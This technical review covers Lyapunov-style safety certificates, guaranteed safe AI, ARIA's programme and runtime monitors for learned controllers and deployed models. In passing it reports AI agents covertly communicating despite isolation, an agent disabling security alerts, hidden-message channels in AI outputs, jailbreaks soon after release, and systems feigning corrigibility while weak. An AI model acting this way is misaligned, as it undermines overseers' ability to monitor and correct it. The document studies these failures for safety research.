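Other recent proposals assume the decrease condition. In *CENTRY* (2026), a model for regulating AI risk, V is the sum of the squared amounts by which three risk ratings exceed their limits. *CENTRY* assumes a bound on the expected change in V, which implies that V falls if regulation is effective often enough. It notes that a fall in the average rating would not be enough. For example, if a rating exceeds its limit by 1 and the excess becomes 0 or 1.9 with equal probability, the average excess falls to 0.95 but the average square rises to about 1.8.

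*AOI* (2025) applies a Lyapunov function to a system of language-model agents. The function measures how far the information the agents use is from an ideal version. The proof assumes that each step multiplies this distance by a factor α below 1 and adds an error of at most ε, so the distance eventually falls to about ε/(1 − α) or less. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, that limit is 0.5, ten times the largest error a single step can add. Checking the assumption requires knowing the ideal version.

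*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models alignment as a single number between 0 and 1 that follows an assumed differential equation. The paper proves that this range is an invariant set, meaning that the number stays within it. But the range includes zero, and alignment decays exponentially towards zero without oversight.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) builds a supermartingale from a language model's observed failures, so it doesn't need an equation for the weights. It still needs a limit on how far the safe threshold can move when the model is updated. For behavioural contracts like those of Bhardwaj and colleagues, a quantitative theorem about robustness to drift is an open problem, according to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026).

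### Staying close to the training data

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) borrows the idea of prompting from language models but tests it on simulated robots, whose controllers are transformers trained on recorded behaviour. The state is the robot's situation together with its action, and V depends on how common that combination is in the recordings, as estimated by a model trained on them.

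Before acting, the controller generates several possible runs. The program scores each run by how familiar its least familiar step is, then gives the controller part of the highest-scoring run as a prompt. The controller generates more runs, and the program keeps the one with the most steps on which V does not rise. Part of this run becomes the final prompt. The weights do not change during this process.

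The method improves safety if the recorded behaviour was mostly safe. Han and colleagues scored unsafe behaviour on 12 navigation tasks, scaling the score so that 1 is the permitted limit. For a controller trained with information about unsafe behaviour, the method reduced the average score from 1.18 to 0.895 with almost no change in reward. The number of tasks over the limit fell from nine to three, though the score rose on one of those three. When the recordings showed mediocre performance, a simulated one-legged hopper failed in every run, with or without the method. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well the data cover the situations the robot meets.

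The theorem bounds the probability that the selected run leaves an invariant set, and the bound goes to zero as the controller simulates more runs. But these runs take place in a learned model of the world, so simulating more of them will not reveal a hazard that the model leaves out. One term of the bound also shrinks as a run gets longer, which is hard to explain because a longer run has more chances to leave the set.

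### Alignment as feedback control

The post *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* makes a broader case for applying control theory to recursive self-improvement (RSI). Engineers can't get a rocket to Mars just by choosing a perfect launch angle, because small errors grow on the way. They have to measure the rocket's deviation and correct it during the flight. The post argues that a model that keeps learning likewise needs regular correction, and that perfect values at the start are neither achievable nor necessary.

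The argument is sound, though limited. Suppose each round of learning doubles a model's misalignment, and developers then remove 60 per cent of the misalignment they measure. Each round multiplies the misalignment by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so an initial value of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.001 in ten rounds. Without correction, it would grow to about 10. The developers do not need to know in advance what the misalignment will be.

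They do need to measure the error, however. If their tests always read 0.1 too low, the error settles at 0.3 instead of zero. Learning then doubles it to 0.6, the tests show 0.5, and the correction removes 60 per cent of 0.5, which brings the error back to 0.3. If each correction instead uses the previous round's measurement, the error swings back and forth, and the swings grow by about 10 per cent a round. The post mentions the danger of delay and suggests pausing the system after each round while people test and correct it.

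The correction must also move the model in roughly the expected direction. The post lists further training, edits to the model and changes to its activations as possible ways to move it back towards the target. It argues that a rough estimate of their effects is enough, as long as the estimate does not get the direction backwards. Emergent misalignment shows that a language model is not guaranteed to move in the expected direction.

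Commenters on the post objected that the target is vague and that nobody has a reliable way to measure the distance from it. One argued that with such a measure, developers could train the model to reduce the error and would not need control theory. That goes a little too far, because repeated measurement and training is already a form of feedback, and delays could still make it unstable. But defining the target and measuring the distance from it is the harder problem. Another commenter suggested that a system might be misaligned from the start and accept correction only while it is weak. The post assumes that a mostly aligned system would at least not work against its controllers.

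Ordinary alignment training already has this structure. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes human preference feedback as a closed-loop signal. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) treats the language model as the system under control and a reward model as the source of feedback. That survey also covers control barrier functions, which allow only steps that keep a safety score above a limit. Researchers have used them to steer a model away from toxic text as it writes. That narrower task has a measurable error, and the program can change the text directly. The guarantee applies only to the score, so it does not cover toxic text that scores as safe.

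## Which assumptions break when a certified system is deployed?

A certificate's inequalities refer to a mathematical model of a machine, its surroundings and its controller. They apply to the real machine only if the model's assumptions hold there, at least approximately. Some proofs leave a margin for error that can be calculated.

### How much model error can a proof tolerate?

Suppose a verifier has proved that V falls by at least ε at every step outside the target, according to a model that takes state x to f(x). The real machine instead moves to a state up to a distance d from f(x). If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

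V(real next state) ≤ V(f(x)) + Ld ≤ V(x) − ε + Ld

V therefore cannot rise as long as d is at most ε/L. With ε = 0.05 and L = 10, the tolerance is 0.005. If the state is a position in metres and the controller acts 20 times a second, the model can be wrong by up to 5 millimetres per step, or 0.1 metres per second. Multiplying V by a constant does not change this tolerance, because ε and L scale by the same factor.

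The limit on model error applies at every state the machine may visit. People who learn a dynamics model from data usually report its average error, but a model with an average error of 0.001 can still have an error of 0.1 in one state out of 100.

A model error slightly above the tolerance can turn a permanent guarantee into a temporary one. Suppose noise is present and ε is the average fall in V per step. If the model error is 0.0051 instead of 0.005, V may rise by 0.001 a step on average, and only the finite-time bound from the first section still applies.

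Near the target, V has little room left to fall, so even a small constant error eventually exceeds the margin. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, calculate where this happens. They control a whole distribution of states, such as a robot's speeds over many runs, because the mean speed alone does not determine how often the robot breaks a speed limit. Their inequality has the form

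W(next) − W(now) ≤ −σ(r) + Δ

where W is the Lyapunov function, r is the distance from the target distribution's parameters, σ(r) is a fall that grows with r, and Δ collects the errors from learning and estimation. If σ(r) is 0.1r and Δ is 0.02, W is certain to fall only when r is above 0.2. Shen and colleagues worked out such a certificate for a system with one variable. They also trained controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and these regulated its speed better when they received information about the speed distribution, but no certificate covers them.

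### When the noise is different

A similar calculation gives a distributionally robust bound, which covers every noise distribution close to the assumed one. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If the real distribution of the next state is within Wasserstein distance r of the assumed one, the expected value of V changes by at most Lr, so V still does not rise on average if r is at most ε/L.

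With the tolerance of 0.005, the proof still holds if an unmodelled gust has a 1 per cent chance at each step of moving the state by 0.3, because the average movement is 0.003 per step. A shock of 10 with a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step adds an average of 0.01 and breaks the proof, although it might never occur in a short test.

These averages must hold at each step, whatever has happened before. Suppose a gust is equally likely to push a drone towards a wall or away from it. If the direction is independent at each step, the chance of ten pushes in a row towards the wall is 1 in 1,024. If each gust lasts ten steps, the chance that it pushes towards the wall for all ten is 1 in 2. Single pushes towards the wall are equally frequent in both cases, so their frequency alone can't distinguish the two.

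An adversary can choose the worst disturbance every time, so the proof has to cover every input the adversary can produce. Testers face the same difficulty. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

### One certificate for many models

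A designer who is unsure which model is right can look for a robust certificate, a single V that falls under every model in a set. For example, suppose each step multiplies x by 0.6 + p, where the unknown p lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The multiplier is then between 0.3 and 0.9, so V = x² falls by at least 19 per cent at each step, even if p keeps changing. If p could be as high as 0.5, the multiplier could be 1.1, and no V would work.

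A separate certificate for each model does not guarantee stability if conditions can switch. Suppose two errors, x and y, both halve at every step, but on a dry road the controller also adds 2y to x, and on a wet road it adds 2x to y. Both errors go to zero if the road stays dry or stays wet, but they grow about 4.5-fold every two steps if the surface alternates at every step.

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider models that are only probably right. If the model has at most a probability q of being wrong at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1 in 100,000 and 20 steps a second, this lower bound is about 49 per cent after an hour. The actual probability may be much higher, because a wrong prediction does not always cause a failure.

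### Staying near the training data

A model learned from data tends to be least accurate where it had the fewest examples. A controller that searches for the best action may pick a bad one because the model overestimates how well it will work, a problem known as model exploitation. One remedy is to allow only actions that were common in the training data, but such an action can still lead to a state where the data covers none of the available actions well.

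Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, address this with a function that looks ahead. Let P(s, a) be the density of the training data at state s and action a, so that −log P is large for unfamiliar combinations. They define

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of max over t of −log P(sₜ, aₜ)

This is the least familiar point on the best path that starts with a₀. Suppose one action has a density of 0.5 but leads to a state where no action has a density above 0.01. Another has a density of 0.2 and lets the system stay at 0.2 indefinitely. Requiring a density of at least 0.1 for the current action would permit both, but requiring G to be at least 0.1 would permit only the second.

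From any permitted state and action, there is a next action that does not increase G. The controller can therefore keep the system indefinitely within the set of state-action pairs where G is at or below a given limit, just as the sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function are invariant. The size of this set depends on how the data were collected. In an example with an unstable spiral, data from random actions centred on zero left only a very small set at high density, because the system did not stay where most of the data were. Data from a noisy but stabilising controller left most of the high-density region usable.

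In practice, the program has to learn G from the same limited data. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) reports that a learned G still improved performance over a one-step density limit on several simulated tasks, including a one-legged hopper, a lunar lander and glucose control. Performance depended heavily on the choice of limit. The hopper exploited errors in its model and fell over when the limit was too loose, and stood still when it was too strict.

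The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and exact knowledge of the dynamics and P. Errors in learning G weaken the guarantee by an amount that depends on their size. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that staying near the data does not ensure accurate predictions there. The method makes it more plausible that the model error is below ε/L, but someone still has to establish a bound on the error.

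### Missing variables

A certificate may not hold for the real machine if the model's state leaves out a variable that affects the machine's behaviour. Suppose a lorry's controller has a certificate that uses only position and speed. On a certain slope, gravity adds 0.5 metres a second to the speed every second, and cold brakes can remove 3, so the controller can always slow the lorry. On a long descent the brakes heat up until they can remove only 0.4. The lorry then gains speed whatever the controller does. One-minute tests that start with cold brakes would not reveal the problem. Adding brake temperature to the state would fix the model, but the verifier would have to cover another dimension.

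A certificate for a software agent may leave out a relevant variable, such as messages from other agents. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. A proof that treated each agent as a separate system would have missed this channel.

An AI's answer can also carry a hidden message in details that do not affect its correctness. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then convey at most one bit through the content of its response, by answering or declining, but it might still have other channels, such as the time it takes to reply.

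### People who react to the system

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, after which people get used to it and start driving more aggressively around it. The test then no longer reflects the conditions the car drives in. Even without that change, the test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would have a 37 per cent chance of completing it without a failure. Over three million miles, that chance would fall to 5 per cent.

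A proof has the same weakness if it assumes fixed probabilities for other drivers' actions. The designer could add the drivers' habits to the state, but would need a rule for how those habits change. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check them all, so that the proof covers any reaction in the set. However, a car that must allow for every other driver swerving at any moment may hardly be able to move, so the designer has to exclude some behaviours and risk drivers doing them anyway.

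### Changes to the controller

A certificate for one controller may also cover its replacement if the change is small enough to fit within the tolerance ε/L. Suppose a unit change in the action moves the next state by at most 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.005, the new controller's action can then differ from the old one's by up to 0.05 at every state. Engineers could use this to check a network they have compressed for a cheaper chip, for instance, but they would have to bound the difference at every state, not only on test inputs.

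All such errors count against the same allowance. If the dynamics model is already wrong by 0.003, only 0.002 of the allowance remains, so the actions may differ by at most 0.02.

### Harms outside the specification

A system can meet its specification and still cause harm that the specification doesn't cover. A car required never to drive into anything might meet that requirement by stopping in the fast lane of a motorway, where another car hits it from behind. The designer could add a rule against stopping there, but only if they had anticipated the problem.

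For a chatbot, even the intended rule is hard to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss requiring that it never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed model of the world. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful would remove the need for that model, but researchers would need a reliable way to identify what the chatbot believes.

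Designers often replace the intended measure with a proxy, a simpler measure that usually agrees with it. The two may stop agreeing when a system optimises the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a proxy wrongly passes 1 dangerous plan in 1,000. It will almost certainly reject a single dangerous plan, but a system that searches through 5,000 dangerous plans has more than a 99 per cent chance of finding one that passes, assuming the errors are independent.

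Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, after which further optimisation gains nothing. This reduces the optimisation pressure on the proxy but does not remove the proxy's errors, and a separate performance goal could still push the system towards them.

### The verifier's arithmetic

The verifier can be wrong, as eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition were. Even if its logic is right, rounding can produce a false proof. In 32-bit single precision, neighbouring numbers around 30 million are 2 apart. Steinhardt and Tedrake's function V for the pendulum reached about that size at the edge of its region, while the allowed rise was about 0.03 per step. A program that stored V in single precision could round a rise of 0.9 to zero and accept a step that breaks the inequality.

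Verifiers can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or by using exact fractions. A small separate checker, which the competition's organisers would like, would also protect against it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* proposes one for certificates such as Lyapunov functions, with AI doing the search. An error in the search then wastes time but does not produce a false proof, provided the checker and its axioms are correct.

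### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this kind of proof to AI much more widely. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. A Lyapunov proof for a machine fits this scheme, with the machine's dynamics as the world model. The world model must include every future effect that matters for safety, including the missing variables and human reactions.

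"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, which means no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proved to follow from the laws of physics is at level 4. The paper ranks specifications on a similar scale, where hand-written rules for a few properties are at level 3 and level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context.

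The guarantees also vary in strength. A proof may show that a specification always holds, or that the probability of violating it is below a stated number. The definition also allows an estimate that converges to a valid bound as the computation runs. Such an estimate may still be too low when the computation stops, so it is weaker than the supermartingale bounds, which are valid once the verifier has proved the inequalities.

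### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the physical world lacks a complete set of rules to reason from. For example, engineers proved properties of the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but did not prove that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. Dickson expects at most guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, and none for the most serious AI threats.

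Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last step is doubtful, because a verifier must bound the consequences of every action it permits, while a planner needs only one course of action that works and can correct it along the way.

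*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model need not be exact to support a proof. If a model states only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, a proof based on that limit is sound as long as the limit is true. The post's example of a useful simplification is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose simulator represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. That was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But nobody has a certified bound on the simplification's error, so the example is better evidence that simplified models can be useful than that proofs based on them are sound.

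The dispute is sharper in biology, where Dickson doubts that anyone can prove a DNA synthesis machine safe. The post replies that one could check whether any of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell by interacting with the proteins on the cell's surface, which would not require simulating a human body. If none can, the virus cannot infect people. Such a test would reject some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers proofs in this area wildly beyond the state of the art, because too much of the relevant biology is unknown and the calculations would need quantum chemistry. The check also covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a poison could pass.

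In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic dismissed the idea that a model could be both sound and precise enough to be useful. A commenter also asked how to build a sound model of human psychology, given that the post proposes to contain AIs that could exploit human psychology. The post concedes that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It recommends well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains.

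### A backup controller

The post also answers the objection that proofs may cover only short periods. A system can have a learned controller, a simpler backup controller and a monitor that switches between them. The learned controller may act only if the backup could still make the system safe afterwards. The verifier then needs to check only a few steps ahead, and the learned controller can change freely.

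Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 20 metres a second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres a second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop. If the learned controller holds that speed for steps of a tenth of a second, each step covers 2 metres, so the monitor can permit another step as long as the car is at least 42 metres from the wall. After that step, at least 40 metres remain, so the brakes can still stop the car in time, whatever the learned controller would have done next.

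This leaves the designer less to model, but it still relies on the model of the backup. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, the car needs 50 metres to stop and hits the wall. The monitor can also compare the car's motion with the model's predictions and brake earlier if they disagree, but this only helps if the wet surface shows up in the data soon enough.

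Monitoring is useful even when a system has a real guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor can check some of its conditions while the system runs.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into this approach. Dalrymple started the programme and is now its technical adviser, while Nora Ammann directs it. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could run valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

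That plan has changed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop would therefore probably arrive without it. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools for modelling and proof. In the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

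According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of applications for physical systems, although the first-round projects will run to completion. In one of these, the start-up HASH has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. The main application is now cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

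Dickson's objection is weaker here because a program's instructions are already formal rules. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is also a precedent. According to Ammann, its verified components withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. A proof about software still assumes that the hardware works and that the specification covers the attack.

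ARIA attributes the change of direction to the pace of AI progress, not to doubts about modelling the physical world. It intends to return to physical systems as the tools mature. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is due to end in 2027, and Ammann says it is an open question how quickly its methods can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering.

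## What must be measured to tell whether a certificate still holds?

Measurements cover only the states that the system visits, so they can show that one of a certificate's conditions is false, but they can rarely show that it is true at every state in the region the proof covers. The table lists the quantities worth recording.

| Quantity | Evidence against the certificate | What it leaves open |
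|---|---|---|
| V along the path | V climbs far above its starting value | Whether other starting states are safe |
| Change in V over one step | Any rise in a deterministic system; an average rise over many steps in a noisy one | Whether V falls at unvisited states |
| Gap between the predicted and actual next state | A gap above the tolerance ε/L | The model's error at other states |
| Size of the noise | Shocks larger or more frequent than the proof assumes | Rare shocks that have not yet happened |
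| Distance of the parameters from the edge of a certified region | A parameter outside its limits | Behaviour that the specification omits |
| Change in the inputs | Inputs unlike those the proof assumes | Whether the change does any harm |
| Rate of labelled failures | More failures than the certificate allows | Failures that are rare or that nobody labels |

The readings have to come from the running system. Nagaraj's daily check could never fail because it calculated the change in V from an assumed equation.

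The distance from the current parameters to the edge of the certified region is the easiest quantity to measure, since the computer stores the parameters exactly. If a certified interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the parameter is at 0.57, it is 0.03 from the nearest edge. If each update moves it by at most 0.01, the operator can allow three more updates before someone has to extend the proof. A model outside the region may still be safe, but the certificate no longer covers it.

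The gap between prediction and reality is harder to measure because sensors have errors too. In the earlier example, the tolerance was 5 millimetres per step. A true gap of 8 millimetres would refute the claim that the model is always within tolerance, even if V fell on that step. But if the position sensor can be wrong by 5 millimetres, a measured gap of 8 millimetres could be a true gap of only 3, which is within tolerance.

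### A running score for V

In a noisy system, V rises on some steps even when the certificate is correct, so the operator needs a rule for how many rises are too many. A test supermartingale provides one. Let D be the observed change in V over one step, divided by the largest possible change so that it lies between −1 and 1. The hypothesis is that V does not rise on average, that is, the expected value of D, given the past, is at most zero. The score S starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by a factor, as in the test that Wu and colleagues used to compare two versions of a system. Here the factor is 1 + λD, with a fixed λ between 0 and 1.

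If the hypothesis is true, then

E[Sₙ₊₁ | the past] = Sₙ(1 + λE[D | the past]) ≤ Sₙ

The score also stays positive, because 1 + λD is at least 1 − λ. Ville's inequality therefore applies, so if the alarm goes off when the score reaches 1/α, the probability of a false alarm is at most α, however long the system runs.

Suppose the certificate has failed and V now moves up by 1 with probability 0.55 and down by 1 with probability 0.45. With λ = 0.1, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

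0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005

per step. For α = 0.01 the alarm level is 100, whose logarithm is about 4.6, so the alarm takes about 920 steps. Individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 600 steps. For a controller that acts ten times a second, 920 steps is a minute and a half.

The alarm may come too late, because V rises by about 92 on average over 920 steps. If the system fails when V is 50 above its starting value, it will typically fail after about 500 steps. The operator therefore also needs a limit on V itself, set well below the level at which the system fails.

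The choice of λ affects how soon the alarm sounds. With λ = 0.02 it takes about 2,560 steps. With λ = 0.5 the score tends to shrink even though V is rising, because each fall in V shrinks the score by a larger factor than each rise increases it. An operator who does not know how fast V might drift can average several scores, since the average of test supermartingales is also a test supermartingale. With three scores, using λ = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, the average reaches 100 by the time any one score reaches 300. In the example this takes about 1,140 steps. If V rises with probability 0.75 instead, the averaged score takes at most about 44 steps, while the score with λ = 0.1 alone takes 102.

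Many certificates guarantee more than that V does not rise. If a certificate guarantees that V falls by at least ε per step on average, the operator can use 1 + λ(D + ε) as the factor, with ε on the same scale as D. Suppose the guaranteed fall is 0.1 but V moves up or down with equal probability. The score with this stricter factor reaches 100 in about 920 steps, while the original score tends to zero because V does not rise on average.

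### Why silence is not proof

A monitor may raise no alarm because too little time has passed, or because the system has not visited the states where the certificate fails. If a delivery robot spends a year on level floors, its monitoring data provide no evidence about whether the certificate holds on a ramp it has never used.

A long good period can also delay the alarm for a later failure. Suppose V falls with probability 0.55 for 1,000 steps, so that the score with λ = 0.1 typically shrinks to about 3 in 10 million. If the probabilities then reverse, the alarm takes about 3,900 steps instead of the 920 it would take from a score of 1. Restarting the score at 1 every 1,000 steps avoids this, but each restart creates another chance of a false alarm. The operator could give the k-th restart an allowance of α/(k(k + 1)), as in the error budgets for self-modification. But by the tenth restart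 the alarm level would be 11,000, which the score would take about 1,860 steps to reach at this rate of drift, and it restarts after 1,000. An operator may prefer to keep the level at 100 and accept up to one false alarm per 100 restarts on average.

A lack of alerts can also mean that the monitor is off. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to monitoring notifications. Operators can detect this kind of failure if the monitor sends a regular signal and they treat a missing signal as an alarm.

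### Monitors for an F-15 that learned in flight

NASA's F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System used a neural network that learned during flight so that the aircraft could adapt to damage. It learned corrections to the system's estimates of how the aircraft responds to its controls. The network was a self-organising map, which rearranges its nodes to match the shape of the data.

Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues at West Virginia University built monitors for this network. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* describes four "Lyapunov-like" functions that compare distances within the network with distances in the data. High values mean that the network does not yet represent the data well, so the flight controller should not rely on its output.

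The tests of the monitors used ten-second runs from a flight simulator, with 20 readings a second. At the 100th reading, either the left stabilator, a horizontal tail surface, locked at 3 degrees or the right aileron lost half its surface. The functions spiked when the failure occurred. They fell back towards zero within about 50 readings, or 2.5 seconds, after the stabilator locked, but took longer after the aileron was damaged.

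A second monitor learned a boundary around 40 seconds of normal flight data and measured how far new data fell outside it. Both failures produced large distances, and the damaged aileron produced the larger ones. This monitor detects a change in the data, while the Lyapunov-like functions track whether the network has adapted to it. Neither measures whether the pilot can control the aircraft. Two simulated failures are too few to estimate how often the monitors would give false alarms in turbulence or miss a slower fault.

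*Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005) proves that learning converges within a bounded time when the data do not change over time, and relies on monitors when they do. The dissertation also derives a prediction of how many learning cycles the network needs to settle after a disturbance of a given size. A flight controller could use this prediction to determine how long to ignore the network.

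NASA also tested learning controllers in flight. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* reports on a controller that used the self-organising network's estimates. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* reports on a different neural controller, which flew with a simulated frozen stabilator. These flights tested the controllers, but Liu and colleagues' detection results come only from the simulator.

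### Checking the certificate ahead of the system

Besides recording V at the present state, a monitor can check the certificate's conditions across the small region that the system could reach in the near future. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) do this in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* by running a verifier during operation. If the conditions fail anywhere in that region, the monitor warns before the system gets there.

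The monitor can check far fewer points than a full grid would require. The six-dimensional grid described earlier has a trillion cells, whereas a single path at the same spacing needs only about 100 points. The monitor has to cover a cone of possible paths, so the number of points it checks lies somewhere in between. It needs a model of the system and known limits on the controller's commands, but not access to the controller.

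The proof must account for the time that monitoring and backup control take. If the monitor reads the state every 0.1 seconds and a backup controller needs 5 seconds to make the system safe, each check must finish within 0.1 seconds and cover the next 5.2 seconds. The additional 0.2 seconds cover the time the check takes and the wait for the next result.

Henzinger and colleagues tested such a monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another satellite and must stay within a safe region. The satellite's state has six variables. The certificate is a neural barrier function, which separates the states the satellite can reach from the unsafe ones. Full verification took 50 seconds for the smallest network and 253 seconds for a deeper one, and had not finished after two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor found violations in that eight-layer network. It took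 less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, within the control interval of 100 milliseconds.

Checking further ahead lets the monitor catch violations that a shorter check misses, but it also produces more unnecessary warnings. For a 16-layer network that full verification had shown to be faulty, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. Some of the additional warnings may concern states the satellite would never have visited, because the cone includes every path the command limits allow.

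Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a backup controller may not react in time if the system is already close to leaving its safe set. The monitor also relies on the system model, so any error in the model affects its checks. If a real gust can push the satellite outside the predicted cone, even a correct check of that cone may not cover the satellite's next state.

### Repairing a certificate after release

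Monitoring the certificate is especially useful for stability. No finite recording of a system's path can refute a claim that it eventually settles, because it may still settle after the recording ends. But a single step on which V fails to decrease violates one of the proof's conditions. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) therefore monitors the controller and the certificate together, and uses the states where violations occur as training data to repair both.

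Some changes can invalidate a certificate without any fault in the controller. For example, a new obstacle makes some safe states unsafe. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the old certificate everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. In one dimension, an obstacle between 2 and 3 with a margin of 1 gives a box from 1 to 4.

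Inside the box, the program first tries to adapt the old certificate without changing the controller. If that fails, it adjusts both the certificate and the controller, and as a last resort it retrains both for the box alone. Even if the certificates inside and outside the box are each valid, they may not be valid when combined, because the value could rise when the system crosses from one region to the other. The program therefore also checks every possible entry into the box and exit from it.

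On four benchmarks with five new obstacles, the repair succeeded every time and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded it took 17.3 times as long on average. The repaired controllers earned 16.2 per cent less reward. Tens of seconds is a long time for a moving machine, which would have to stop or use a backup controller during the repair. The method also requires known dynamics and a perception system that identifies the new obstacle correctly.

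### Tests of a deployed model's errors

Many deployed models, such as image classifiers, have no useful V, but an operator can still test whether their error rate has risen. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents a sequential test, built on martingales, that limits the false-alarm rate even if the operator checks the result after every case. It tests for a rise in a risk the operator specifies, such as the error rate, rather than for any change in the inputs. If a hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly brighter images, a test on the inputs may raise an alarm although the diagnoses are as accurate as before.

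The test needs correct answers, or labels, for at least some cases, and these often arrive late. A lender may have to wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays, so a model that goes wrong in January may make bad decisions for a year before the test can detect it.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) instead proposes raising an alarm when production data exceed a chosen threshold significantly more often than before. This can be much faster, but it depends on the link between what the operator can observe and the model's errors staying stable. If a recession makes the same kinds of borrower more likely to default, the applications may look exactly as before, and no test on the model's inputs and outputs alone could then detect the rise in errors.

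The choice of average also affects the delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), which aims to shorten the time to detection, uses the average risk since monitoring began. If a model has an error rate of 5 per cent for its first 10,000 cases and 20 per cent from then on, that average passes 10 per cent after another 5,000 cases. An average over the last 1,000 cases would pass that level after about 330, though a shorter window contains fewer labels and gives a less certain estimate.

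### From alarm to action

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift2Act, which combines the test with a choice of responses. It draws a random sample of cases from a recent window, obtains their labels and calculates an upper bound on the model's average error over that window. If the bound is at most a chosen threshold, the model keeps running, perhaps with small adjustments. If the bound is higher, the system stops making unverified predictions, passes cases to a fallback such as human review, and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version.

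The table shows results for a stream of medical images from several hospitals. The error threshold was 20 per cent, and labels arrived 50 steps late. In the paper's cost units, a label costs 0.05, a handover 0.3, a return to an earlier version 1.5 and retraining 12.

| Response to drift | Cost | Safety violations | Steps to detection | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 |
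| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 18 | 74 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 |
| Drift2Act without the error bound | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 |

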